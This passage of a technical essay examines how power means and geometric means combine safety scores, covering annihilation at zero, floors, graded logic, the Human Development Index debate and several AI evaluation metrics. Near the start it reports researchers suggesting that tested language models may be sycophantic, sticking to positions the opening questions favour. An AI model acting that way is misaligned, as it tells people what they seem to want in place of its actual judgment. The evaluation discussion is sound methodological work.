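Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, none of which is a current frontier model. The search finished quickly, but the exponent it found depended on where it started. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models came out close to the utilitarian exponent of 1 when the search started there, but tended towards higher, more egalitarian exponents when it started at infinity. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 leaned more towards the utilitarian rule in that scenario than Llama 4 did.

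The researchers suggest that the models may be sycophantic, sticking to whatever position the opening questions seem to favour, and propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken the effect. A simpler explanation is that these models had no stable exponent to find. The halving method assumes one exists and will return a precise number even if the answers follow no consistent rule. The first example can also influence human panels, so an evaluator who sets an exponent by questioning people should run the search from both ends and use the result only if the two searches roughly agree.

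## When one zero makes the whole score zero

If a power mean's exponent is 0 or below, one zero makes the total zero. This property is called *annihilation*, and a power mean with a positive exponent lacks it, however small the exponent is.

Suppose system A's score on the avoidance of harm falls from 0.05 to 0, while its other four scores stay at 0.95. At a positive exponent 0^p is 0, so the fifth criterion adds nothing to the sum, and the formula reduces to

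M_p = (0.8 × 0.95^p)^(1/p) = 0.95 × 0.8^(1/p)

The total is 0.76 at p = 1, 0.61 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.1. As p shrinks toward 0, 1/p grows and 0.8^(1/p) approaches 0 but stays positive. At p = 0 the total is a product with 0^0.2 = 0 as one factor, so the total is 0.

How close a small positive exponent p comes to acting as a veto depends on the number of criteria. If a system scores zero on a criterion of weight w and perfectly on the rest, its total is (1 − w)^(1/p). At p = 0.1, that is 0.11 with five equally weighted criteria and 0.60 with twenty.

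When the exponent is negative, a score of 0 would mean dividing by 0. Mathematicians therefore replace the zero with a small positive number and take the value the total approaches as that number shrinks toward 0. For A at p = −1, a harm score of 0.01 gives a total of 0.048, and a harm score of 0.001 gives 0.005. The upper bound from the previous section shows that the total can't exceed the lowest score times a fixed multiplier, w^(1/p), so the total must go to 0 as that score does.

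Annihilation doesn't depend on the weights or on the number of zeros. A zero brings the total to 0 whether the criterion's weight is 0.001 or 0.9, and a system that fails one criterion completely ties with a system that fails all of them. At exponents of 0 and below, the power mean therefore has a gate on every criterion, with the threshold at a score of 0.

### Scores close to zero

A system that scores 0.01 on a criterion has failed it almost as badly as one that scores 0, yet their totals can differ greatly. If a system scores 0.01 on one of twenty equally weighted criteria and 1 on the other nineteen, its total is 0.95 at p = 1, 0.79 at p = 0, 0.17 at p = −1 and 0.015 at p = −8. At p = 0 it ranks above a system that scores 0.70 on every criterion, but its total would fall to 0 if its lowest score dropped from 0.01 to 0.

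Write s for the low score and w for its weight, with every other score at 1. The total is then

M_p = (1 − w + w s^p)^(1/p), or s^w at p = 0

At p = 0, each tenfold fall in s multiplies the total by 10^(−w). That factor is 0.63 with five criteria and 0.89 with twenty, so with twenty each tenfold fall lowers the total by only 11%. At a negative exponent, w s^p soon becomes much larger than 1 − w as s shrinks. The total is then approximately w^(1/p) × s, so halving the low score halves the total. With twenty criteria, the multiplier w^(1/p) is 20 at p = −1 and only 1.45 at p = −8.

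| Score on the failing criterion | p = 0, five criteria | p = 0, twenty criteria | p = −1, five criteria | p = −1, twenty criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.048 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 10^−6 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| 10^−9 | 0.016 | 0.355 | below 10^−8 | about 2 × 10^−8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nineteen of twenty criteria score 1, the geometric mean makes more than half of its fall to zero while the remaining score is below one in a million, which no ordinary test can measure. Suppose the remaining criterion is harm, scored as the share of 100 test prompts that the system handles safely. The two lowest possible scores are then 0 and 0.01. The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 0.79 between them, so a single prompt decides whether the system looks worthless or respectable. The same prompt raises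 the total from 0 to 0.17 at p = −1, and to 0.015 at p = −8. A negative exponent is stricter than p = 0 but makes the jump at zero smaller, because near-failures already score badly.

The table also shows how extra criteria dilute a near-failure. An evaluator who adds criteria can offset this by lowering the exponent. The multiplier w^(1/p) stays the same if the exponent is proportional to the logarithm of the number of criteria. For example, an exponent of −1 with five criteria corresponds to about −1.86 with twenty, and a single score of 0.01 then gives a total of about 0.05 in both cases. A true zero needs no such adjustment.

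### Putting a floor under the zeros

Programs often calculate a geometric mean by averaging logarithms, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. A common fix is to replace each zero with a *floor*, a small positive number such as 10^−9, but then one zero no longer makes the total zero. A system that scores 0 on one of five criteria and perfectly on the other four now totals 0.016. If there are twenty criteria and it scores perfectly on the other nineteen, it totals 0.355 and outranks a system that scores 0.35 on every criterion.

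The size of the floor also affects the penalty for complete failure. With twenty criteria, the geometric mean gives the failing system 0.50 if the floor is 10^−6 and 0.25 if it is 10^−12. At p = −1, a floor of 10^−9 leaves the total at about 0.00000002, which hardly differs from 0, so floors are mainly a problem for the geometric mean. An evaluator who wants one zero to make the geometric mean zero can have the program return 0 whenever any score is 0, before it takes logarithms.

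If a program replaces only exact zeros with a small positive floor, a worse score can produce a higher total. With a floor of 10^−9, a system that scores 0 on one criterion ranks above an otherwise identical system that scores 10^−12. Raising every score below the floor to the floor avoids this.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has had to deal with zeros since 2010, when it introduced several indices based on the geometric mean. One measures gender inequality, partly through women's share of seats in parliament. Where a country reported no women in parliament, UNDP entered 0.1 per cent, partly because it reasoned that women there have some political influence anyway. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, asks why it chose 0.1 per cent and not 0.01 or 0.001. If influence outside parliament counts, he argues, UNDP should measure it for every country.

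Anand also explains why the choice matters so much. In a geometric mean of three numbers, x enters as x^(1/3), and the slope of that curve grows without limit as x approaches 0. The total is therefore most sensitive where the analyst has inserted an invented number. The designers of UNDP's inequality-adjusted index tested several replacement values and conceded that the rankings changed. Anand sees only two honest options, accepting a total of zero when a component is truly zero or using another formula. He followed his own advice in a study of incomes in Malaysia, where he dropped the inequality measures that could not handle people with no income.

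UNDP still makes one such adjustment. To measure inequality in schooling, it divides the geometric mean of people's years of schooling by the arithmetic mean and subtracts the result from 1. It first adds one year to everyone's schooling because the geometric mean "does not allow zero values" (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025). Suppose one person has had no schooling and another has had eight years. Without the adjustment, the geometric mean is 0 and inequality is 1, the maximum. With the extra year, the figures become 1 and 9, with a geometric mean of 3 and an arithmetic mean of 5, so inequality is 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead would give 0.78.

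### Mandatory and desirable criteria

In a power mean, one exponent controls both how strict the score is and whether a single zero makes the whole score zero, which is called annihilation. An evaluator might want a strict rule that still gives a score above zero when one criterion is zero, or a milder rule that gives zero. Jozo Dujmović, a computer scientist who has worked on the problem since the 1970s, built a system called *graded logic* that separates strictness from annihilation.

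Graded logic extends ordinary logic to statements that are partly true. A criterion score of 0.70 means that the statement "this system fully meets the criterion" is true to degree 0.70. In ordinary logic, "x and y" is false if either part is false. Graded logic has many kinds of "and", which Dujmović divides into two groups. *Hard conjunctions* suit mandatory requirements because a single zero makes the total zero, a property called annihilation. *Soft conjunctions* lack this property, though a low score still lowers the total, so they suit requirements that are desirable but not essential.

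To measure how strict a rule is, Dujmović introduced *andness*. Imagine that each criterion score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and work out the average total that the rule would produce. With n criteria, the maximum averages n/(n + 1) and the minimum averages 1/(n + 1). Andness is the distance from the maximum's average down to the rule's average, as a fraction of the distance from the maximum's down to the minimum's. Written out, this is the formula that Bai, Dujmović and Wang (2025), in *BACON*, give for equally important criteria:

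andness = n/(n − 1) − (n + 1)/(n − 1) × (the rule's average total)

Andness is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the arithmetic mean and 1 for the minimum. For two criteria, it equals 2 minus three times the average total. The geometric mean of x and y is √x × √y, and the average of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3. The average total is therefore (2/3)² = 4/9, and the andness is 2 − 12/9 = 2/3. For the harmonic mean, integrating 2xy/(x + y) over all pairs of scores gives an average total of (4/3)(1 − ln 2), or about 0.409, and an andness of about 0.77.

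| Rule for two criteria | Average total | Andness | Annihilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.500 | 0.50 | no |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.58 | no |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.444 | 0.67 | yes |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.409 | 0.77 | yes |
| Minimum | 0.333 | 1.00 | yes |
| Plain product | 0.250 | 1.25 | yes |

Dujmović puts the boundary between soft and hard conjunction at an andness of 0.75. He thinks this value best matches how people reason, though a designer can change it. By that standard the geometric mean is soft, even though one zero makes its whole score zero, and the harmonic mean is just barely hard. The geometric mean stays soft as criteria are added. Its andness is 0.65 with five criteria and 0.64 with twenty, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.63.

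For a desired andness α between 0.5 and 0.75, graded logic blends the arithmetic mean, with a share of 3 − 4α, and a hard conjunction of andness 0.75, with a share of 4α − 2. At α = 2/3, the shares are one third and two thirds. If one of two equally weighted scores is 1 and the other is 0, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 and the hard conjunction is 0, so the blend gives 0.17. The geometric mean also has an andness of 2/3, but it gives 0. As α rises to 0.75, the arithmetic mean's share falls to 0, so the blend's score when one input is 0 also falls continuously to 0.

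Bai and colleagues use such rules in a model that learns to make decisions, such as diagnosing breast cancer. The model combines features two at a time and learns the andness of each step, from which a reader can see whether a feature is mandatory or only desirable. A designer of safety scores would probably prefer to set these roles in advance, because learned values reflect past decisions, which may have been too lenient.

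A weakness of andness as a guide to safety is that it averages over all combinations of scores as if they were equally likely. The systems an evaluator compares may mostly score above 0.90, with one or two bad exceptions. Two rules with the same andness can disagree sharply about those exceptions, as the blend and the geometric mean do.

Graded logic can also make one criterion mandatory, so that a zero on it makes the total zero, and another desirable, so that a zero on it alone only lowers the total. A power mean cannot do both in the same formula. Dujmović's method averages the two scores first, then combines the result with the mandatory score through a hard conjunction. Suppose harm is mandatory, brevity is desirable, and the evaluator uses the harmonic mean in the second step. With 0.60 on harm and 0 on brevity, the average is 0.30 and the total is 0.40. With the same harm score and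 1 on brevity, the average is 0.80 and the total is 0.69. If the harm score is 0, the total is 0 whatever the brevity score.

### What counts as zero

All of these rules take the scores as given, but the evaluator has to decide which performance earns a 0. Suppose a system leaks personal data on 2% of test prompts, and a score of 1 means never leaking. If 0 means leaking on every prompt, the system's privacy score is 0.98. If 0 means leaking on 5% of prompts or more, the same system scores 0.60. If the limit is 2%, it scores 0, and the total is also 0 when p is 0 or below.

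As with the ratings from 1 to 5 in the previous section, moving the scale's zero point can change a ranking even if no score is zero. At p = 0, A's geometric mean is 0.53 and B's is 0.70. Adding 1 to every score raises these to 1.72 for A and 1.70 for B, which puts A ahead. A overtakes B once the added constant exceeds about 0.56. Adding a constant doesn't change the weighted sum's ranking.

This happens because a geometric mean depends on ratios. Before the addition, A's good scores are 19 times its bad one. Afterwards they are 1.95 against 1.05, less than twice as much, so the low score gets little extra emphasis. As the constant c grows, the ranking under any exponent approaches that of the weighted sum. (If c is much larger than x, then (c + x)^p is approximately c^p × (1 + px/c), which is linear in x.) Placing the zero far below the actual scores therefore works much like raising the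 exponent, while moving it closer makes the rule stricter.

### Zeros in product design

Industrial engineers met this problem decades ago. In 1980 George Derringer and Ronald Suich published *Simultaneous Optimization of Several Response Variables*, which proposed a method for designing products that must do well on several measurements at once. Their method converts each measurement into a *desirability* between 0 and 1 and then takes the geometric mean. For a measurement y that should be high, the designer chooses a lower limit L, below which the product is unacceptable, and a target T, above which further improvement has no value. Between the two,

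desirability = ((y − L)/(T − L))^r

The desirability is 0 at or below L and 1 at or above T. The designer picks the exponent r, which sets how fast the desirability rises between L and T but doesn't change where it is zero. Under the geometric mean, changing r has exactly the same effect as changing the criterion's weight, because raising one factor of a product to the power r multiplies its exponent by r.

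Their main example was a rubber compound for tyre treads, measured on abrasion resistance, stiffness, stretch before breaking, and hardness. The abrasion index had a lower limit of 120 and a target of 170. The best recipe they found had an index of about 129.5, which gave it a desirability of 0.19. The other three desirabilities were 1.00, 0.66 and 0.93, and the geometric mean of all four was 0.58.

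The score depended heavily on the lower limit. With a limit of 100 instead of 120, the same compound would have scored 0.71. With a limit of 129 it would have scored about 0.29, and with 130 it would have scored 0. Tyre designers can defend their choice of limit with customer requirements or road tests, but many safety criteria have no comparable standard, so the evaluator has to argue for the limit directly.

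### The Human Development Index and its lower limits

The best-documented dispute over a geometric mean concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), in which UNDP combines scores from 0 to 1 for health, education and income. In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of these scores with the geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Anand quotes the reasons UNDP gave at the time, which were that under the new formula a country could no longer fully make up for poor performance in one dimension with good performance in another, and that changes in any dimension would not go unnoticed. Anand replies to the last point with a counterexample. A country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0 has an arithmetic mean of 0.3 and a geometric mean of 0. If its first score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0. A geometric mean of 0 makes it clear that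 a dimension has failed, but it stays at 0 however much the other dimensions improve.

UNDP's lower limits for 2025, which it calls "natural zeros", are 20 years for life expectancy, 0 years for schooling and 100 dollars for yearly income per head. The first rests on historical evidence that no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20 years, so the health score should not bring any country's total close to zero. The income limit is low because poor economies have a lot of unpaid and subsistence production that official figures miss.

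UNDP sets the lower limit for schooling at zero on the ground that societies can subsist without formal education. That reasoning fits poorly with a geometric mean, since a country with no schooling at all would have an HDI of 0 regardless of its people's health and income. This is unlikely in practice because the education score is the arithmetic mean of two numbers, one for the schooling that adults have had and one for the schooling that children can expect. Benin scores 0.213 on the first and 0.578 on the second, so its education score is 0.396. A country whose adults had never been to school would still have a positive education score if its children were enrolled. UNDP defends this on the ground that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. An evaluator can group safety criteria in the same way, letting high scores offset low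 ones within each group, so that the total falls to zero only when a whole group scores zero.

### Zimbabwe's income score

In 2010 Zimbabwe came close to the lower limit for income. The limit was then 163 dollars per head, and Zimbabwe's income was 176. Its income score was therefore about 0.01, and its HDI was 0.14, the lowest in the world. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was next, at 0.24. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index*, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe could match that score by raising its life expectancy from 47 years to 154, its schooling measure from 8.2 years to 41, or its income from 176 dollars to 240.

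The formula explains these figures. Raising the geometric mean of three numbers from 0.14 to 0.24 requires multiplying their product by (0.24/0.14)³, which is about 5. Zimbabwe could not have achieved this through better health alone, because its health score was about 0.43, and five times that is more than 2, while the maximum score is 1. Its income score was only about 0.01, so an extra 64 dollars a year per person was enough to multiply it by five.

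Ravallion blames both the geometric mean and the lower limit, which he calls "arguably too high". If the limit had been 100 dollars, with everything else unchanged, Zimbabwe's income score would have been about 0.08 and its HDI about 0.27, nearly double the published figure. Under the old arithmetic mean, the same change would have added only about 0.02 to the HDI. The lower limit was a minor technical choice before 2010, but the geometric mean made it one of the most consequential numbers in the index, at least for the poorest countries.

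The wider objection is to the trade-offs the formula implies, such as the money value of a year of life. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that UNDP's reports had never openly discussed that value. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Anand argues on moral grounds that an extra year of life should count equally in any country, and recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

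### The replies

Much of the public argument was about Africa. William Easterly and Laura Freschi, drawing on Ravallion's work, complained that the new formula made the continent look worse than it should. Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research for the report, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by how well particular countries score. His principle was that the less a country has of something, the more it should gain from an improvement. The old index had this property only for income, to which it applied a logarithm.

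*Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a rejoinder from New York University's Development Research Institute, applied both means to the same 2010 data to isolate the effect of the formula. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean considerably lowered the scores of countries with a low HDI, a disproportionate number of which were in sub-Saharan Africa. This is again because the geometric mean depends on ratios. Scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 have the same spacing as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0.4% below the arithmetic mean for the first set and 3.9% below it for the second.

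Rodríguez is right that an unwelcome ranking doesn't refute a formula. But his principle supports any exponent below 1, not 0 in particular, and it doesn't determine where the lower limits belong. Ravallion's alternative was one of a family of indices by Satya Chakravarty, which apply a function that rises more and more slowly to each of the three scores and then add the results. If that function is a power between 0 and 1, the index ranks countries exactly as a power mean with that exponent does, so low scores get extra emphasis but one zero doesn't make the total zero. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, published later in *Review of Income and Wealth*, accepts that Chakravarty's indices imply more sensible tradeoffs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

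How far the criticism applies to safety scores depends on what the total is used for. A government may use the HDI to decide what to improve, and a formula that makes health care look nearly worthless in Zimbabwe could mislead it. If an evaluator uses the total only to decide whether a system is acceptable, it may be right that better honesty adds almost nothing while the system is still failing on harm. But the objection to the income limit applies in full. A system can score near zero because the evaluator set a limit just below its performance, and the total alone won't show this.

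### Do the rankings change much?

For most countries the choice of mean makes little difference. Benin's HDI for 2023 is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean of its three scores would be 0.525. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, ranked 189 countries on HDI data for 2019, using every whole-number exponent from −5 to 5. Norway came first under the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means. Among the top twenty countries on the HDI, none moved more than two places between these three means. Among the bottom twenty, the largest shift was seven places. Between the harmonic and arithmetic means, Eritrea rose from 183rd to 176th and Guinea-Bissau fell from 173rd to 180th.

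Mariani and colleagues also looked for the exponent whose ranking differs least, in total, from the rankings under all the others. It was 0, which they took as a reason to prefer the geometric mean. But the result depends on the range of exponents they chose. When they repeated the calculation with exponents from −1 to 5, the answer was 2. In both cases it was the midpoint of the range, which they say is expected because a power mean always rises with its exponent. The finding is therefore weak support for the geometric mean and does not justify an exponent of 0 for a safety score.

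The same paper also proposes penalising uneven scores by multiplying the power mean by a factor that shrinks as the scores spread out. At p = 1 the result is the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by the mean. For A that is 0.77 − 0.17 = 0.60, below B's 0.70, so the penalty reverses their ranking without annihilation. If A's harm score falls to 0, the result only drops to 0.57, so the penalty barely distinguishes a bad failure from a complete one.

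The rankings of countries were so stable for two reasons. First, the three scores are strongly correlated, at 0.82 to 0.87, so few countries do well on two and badly on the third. Second, no country scored near zero on any of them. The lowest scores were 0.51 on health, 0.25 on education and 0.31 on income. System A has neither feature, so its total falls from 0.77 at p = 1 to 0.21 at p = −1, while Benin's would fall only from 0.525 to about 0.505.

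## Power means and related rules in AI evaluation

When one language model grades another's answer, it often splits the answer into separate statements and gives each a verdict. The evaluator then combines the verdicts into a score, usually by taking their arithmetic mean. Suppose a medical chatbot lists three symptoms of a heart attack correctly, then sends the patient to a therapist when the source text calls for immediate hospital admission. The answer scores 0.75, and common pass marks lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

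Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, starts from this example and replaces the arithmetic mean with a power mean. The evaluator sets the exponent through a parameter called the temperature, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature that controls the randomness of a model's output.

### Setting strictness with a temperature

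A judge model first extracts the statements from the answer and assigns each statement one of five verdicts with fixed values: 1.0 for Fully, 0.9 for Mostly, 0.7 for Partially, 0.3 for Minor and 0.0 for None. If the criterion is faithfulness to a source text, Fully means that the source supports the whole statement and None means that the statement is unrelated to the source. The values are deliberately spaced unevenly so that small flaws lower the score only slightly. The middle of the scale is lenient, since a statement that the chatbot half invented can still score 0.7.

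The temperature T runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and fixes the exponent:

p = −8 + 20.25 × (T − 0.1)/0.9

At T = 0.1 the exponent is −8, which Meshkov chose because lower values barely changed the results. At T = 1.0 it is 12.25, which makes T = 0.5 correspond to the arithmetic mean. Meshkov recommends temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3 for medicine, finance and security; 0.4 to 0.6 for education and company systems; and 0.7 to 1.0 for chatbots and creative work.

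The exponent crosses 0 at a temperature T of about 0.456. Below that temperature, the program scores a None verdict as 10^−9 instead of 0, but the total is still practically zero when the exponent is clearly negative. Finally, the program multiplies the power mean by a penalty of (1 − f)^(1.5 − T), where f is the share of statements with a None verdict. The penalty's exponent is 1.4 at T = 0.1 and 0.5 at T = 1.0.

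The table shows the whole procedure applied to two answers of four statements each. Both have three Fully verdicts, but the fourth is Minor in one and None in the other.

| Temperature | Exponent | Fourth verdict Minor | Fourth verdict None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −8 | 0.36 | about 0 |
| 0.30 | −3.5 | 0.44 | about 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.125 | 0.73 | 0.00001 |
| 0.47 | 0.325 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
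| 0.70 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 12.25 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The score for the answer with a None verdict rises from 0.00001 to 0.56 as the temperature increases from 0.45 to 0.50. Both temperatures are in the range that Meshkov calls balanced and describes as close to existing tools. An evaluator who changes the temperature without checking the exponent could easily switch between a rule where one failed criterion brings the score close to zero and one where it doesn't. Even T = 0.5 doesn't reproduce the ordinary average of 0.75, because the None verdict counts in both the mean and the penalty.

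Meshkov suggests that an expert would give the medical answer 0.3 to 0.5. The recommended strict temperatures produce such scores only if the judge marks the dangerous advice as Minor. If the judge marks it as None, the total is zero. A safety evaluator may well prefer the zero, but the result then depends on which of two neighbouring verdicts the judge chooses.

The lenient end has a similar problem. In Meshkov's second example, a support bot tells a user to restart the router, check the cables and check the account balance, and only the last tip lacks support in the source. He thinks an expert would give this answer 0.8 to 0.9, but with a None verdict on the third tip, even the most lenient temperature gives only 0.79.

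### What the tests on summaries and dialogues found

Meshkov compared the method with two software libraries for evaluating AI systems, RAGAS and DeepEval. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind the current frontier, was the judge for all three. RAGAS takes the arithmetic mean of yes-or-no verdicts, while DeepEval uses three verdict levels.

The test items came from two public datasets. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article and for relevance, and USR contains dialogue replies that people rated for how well they fit the context. For each of these three ratings, Meshkov divided the items into five bands by score and drew about equally from each band, which gave 172, 196 and 198 items. Meshkov measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the items exactly as the human raters do and about 0 if the two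 rankings are unrelated.

| Method | SummEval, faithfulness | SummEval, relevance | USR, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshkov, T = 0.2 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Meshkov, T = 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.480 | 0.168 |
| Meshkov, T = 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.173 |
| RAGAS | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.171 |
| DeepEval | 0.395 | 0.315 | −0.052 |

The exponent made little difference. Raising it from −5.75 (T = 0.2) to 10 (T = 0.9) changed the correlation on faithfulness by only 0.025. The best correlation, 0.667, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.561 to 0.755 and comes from a lenient setting, where the highest verdicts dominate the mean.

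Meshkov then removed the parts of the method one at a time. On faithfulness, replacing the power mean with the arithmetic mean lowered the correlation by 0.004, while dropping the penalty for None verdicts lowered it by 0.057. The second effect is probably larger because of the exponent of 10. If the source fully supports one statement out of eight and is unrelated to the other seven, the power mean alone gives the answer 0.81, and the penalty lowers this to 0.23. The penalty compensates for a lenient exponent, so the comparison doesn't show that a penalty works better than a strict exponent would.

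Meshkov reports that the method beat RAGAS on relevance by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.041, where p is the p-value, not the exponent). But the best temperature was 0.5, where the power mean is the arithmetic mean, so the exponent cannot explain the gain. Meshkov credits the five verdict levels, because merging them into two cut the correlation from 0.480 to 0.236. RAGAS achieved a much higher 0.411 with two levels, which suggests that merging verdicts afterwards is a poor substitute for asking the judge a yes-or-no question. He also picked the best of five temperatures on the same items he used for the comparison, which favours his method somewhat.

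Rank correlation is a weak test of strictness because it depends only on the order of the scores. At T = 0.2, every answer with a None verdict scores around a billionth. The order among those answers depends almost entirely on the share of None verdicts, as it does at T = 0.3. This may be why the two temperatures gave identical correlations, to three decimals, on all three tests. Average absolute error, which does depend on the size of the scores, was 0.356 on faithfulness for Meshkov's method at its best temperature and 0.259 for RAGAS.

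None of the three tests involved safety failures. Someone rating a news summary for consistency has no reason to fail it for one unsupported sentence, so it is unsurprising that lenient settings did well there. Drawing equally from five bands also produced many mediocre items, whereas a safety evaluator expects mostly good answers and a few very bad ones. The results are therefore not evidence for or against a strict exponent for safety scores. One way to test such an exponent would be to ask experts whether they would accept answers with a single serious failure, then check which exponent best predicts their decisions.

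### Choosing a rule by its behaviour near zero

A designer can also choose an exponent by deciding in advance how one failed component should affect the total. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this for solutions to mathematical problems. A silent failure is a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. In the paper's example, someone buys an item for 40 dollars and sells it for 55. The model calculates 55 − 40 = 10, adds an invented adjustment of 5 dollars, and gets the correct profit of 15.

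Their score has four components, each between 0 and 1:

- how credible the individual steps are
- how well the reasoning supports the answer, which includes whether the answer changes as predicted when someone alters a key step
- how far repeated attempts at the problem agree on the answer
- how similar the reasoning is among the attempts that give the most common answer

The total is 100 times the weighted geometric mean of the four components, with a tiny constant added to each. Shukla and colleagues regard every component as necessary evidence, so they want the total to approach zero when any component does. They reject the arithmetic mean because three components at 0.9 and one at zero would still average 0.68. They also reject the minimum because it changes abruptly and lets one badly calibrated component determine the total.

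They also derive the formula from conditions on the total, including one that a one per cent change in a component must always change the total by the same percentage, which is the component's weight. But this condition yields the geometric mean almost by itself. The harmonic mean also goes to zero with any component and rises smoothly, and only the condition on percentages excludes it. Someone who thinks losses should count for more when a component is already low has no reason to accept that condition.

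The geometric mean penalizes a low score fairly mildly here. With equal weights and three components at 0.9, a fourth component at 0.1 leaves a total of 52 out of 100, and one at 0.01 leaves 29. For the individual steps, Shukla and colleagues use a stricter rule that blends the geometric mean of the step scores with the lowest step score. This counters the dilution of a low score in a long solution. If one step in a solution of twenty scores 0.05 and the others score 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.84, while an equal blend with the minimum gives 0.45.

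Shukla and colleagues' treatment of missing evidence is perhaps the most useful part of their work for anyone who wants one failed criterion to bring the total to zero. Under a geometric mean, entering 0 for a component the evaluator failed to measure would reduce the solution's total to 0. Their second component needs at least two valid alterations of key steps, and if fewer pass the checks, the procedure gives no score instead of a 0. This could happen often. They calculate that if each proposed alteration has a 55% chance of passing, three proposals will yield fewer than two valid ones 42.5% of the time, and five proposals 13.1% of the time.

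So far the score is only a design. Shukla and colleagues have planned a study that would compare the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean, the minimum and a learned formula on 2,400 annotated solutions, but they have not reported any results.

Work on self-driving cars offers a rule with measured results. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, score how safely a car perceives its surroundings. One score covers objects and the other covers lanes. The object score accounts for how soon a collision could happen and how badly it would injure people, and it gives the worst case sixteen times the weight of an ordinary one. To combine the two scores, they take a power mean of the shortfalls from 1, with an exponent of 5:

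S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)^5 + (1 − S_lane)^5)/2)^(1/5)

As with any rule for losses, a higher exponent is stricter. The worse score counts for more, but a single zero does not make the total zero. If the object score is 0 and the lane score is 1, the total is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 0.13. The designers divide their scale into five classes, and the lowest, labelled a high risk of fatality, extends to 0.20. A complete failure on one task therefore always puts the total in the lowest class.

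The guarantee that a zero on one task puts the total in the lowest class depends on the number of tasks, which Gamerdinger and colleagues hope to increase by adding traffic sign recognition. With three equally weighted tasks, a zero on one can leave a total as high as 0.197, just inside the lowest class. With four, the total can reach 0.24, which is outside it. Doubling the exponent to 10 would lower that four-task total to 0.13.

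After taking the power mean, the scoring method adjusts the result for combinations of errors, which no power mean can do by itself. The score drops further if the car misjudges its lane and also misses an object in the lane it thinks it is following.

The metric was tested on 4,995 frames from 159 accident scenarios, using statistical models of sensors rather than real detectors. The F1 score, a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.974 for objects. The final safety score averaged 0.552 and fell as low as 0.012. In one scene, the car misses a vehicle approaching from the left, and over 28 frames the object score drops from 0.74 to 0.04 while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

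This contrast comes from the object score, which gives more weight to dangerous misses before any power mean is applied. Gamerdinger and colleagues report choosing their parameters after large ablation studies, but their published results compare the metric with conventional measures, not with versions that use other exponents. These results don't show whether an exponent of 5 works better than 2, or better than taking the lower score.

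### When a strong score should make up for a weak one

A geometric mean suits components that are all necessary, but designers sometimes apply it to components that are not. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rate models on the four risks that the EU AI Act's Code of Practice puts first. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and published the results on an interactive dashboard.

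A slider on the dashboard combines a model's safety score s with a measure of its general capability c, both out of 100:

total = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 the total is the safety score alone. As w rises, more capable models lose more points. Emmerson and colleagues want users to see that risk depends on both a model's capabilities and its behavior.

The formula fits that purpose poorly at the extremes. A model that agrees to every harmful request but is too weak to help with any of them scores 0 on both s and c. Its total is 0 for every w below 1, the same as for a model that is equally willing and highly capable. Yet harm requires both willingness and ability, so lacking either should keep the risk low. A high score on one factor should therefore make up for a low score on the other, but annihilation prevents this.

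Multiplying the two dangers together can rank models differently. If risk is (100 − s) × c/100, a model with s = 5 and c = 5 has a risk of about 5, and a model with s = 70 and c = 50 has a risk of 15. With w = 0.5, the dashboard's formula gives the first model 22 and the second 59, which makes the weak model look much more dangerous. The multiplied measure also calls for some caution, because a general capability index is only a rough guide to whether a model can help with a particular weapon or attack. Emmerson and colleagues offer the slider as a way to explore assumptions, not as a settled measure of risk.

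### Averaging over answers brings compensation back

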